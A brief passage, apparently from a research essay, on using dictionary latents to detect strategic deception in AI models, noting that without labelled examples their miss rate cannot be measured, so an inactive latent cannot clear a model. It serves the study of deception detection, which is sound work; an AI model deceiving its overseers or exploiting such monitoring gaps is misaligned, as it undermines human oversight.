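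If Smith, Chughtai and Nanda are right that researchers lack labelled examples of strategic deception, that is a good reason to keep using dictionaries to look for it. But without those examples, researchers also can't measure how often the latents they find would miss deception. An active latent could therefore justify an investigation, but researchers couldn't call one off just because the latent was inactive.
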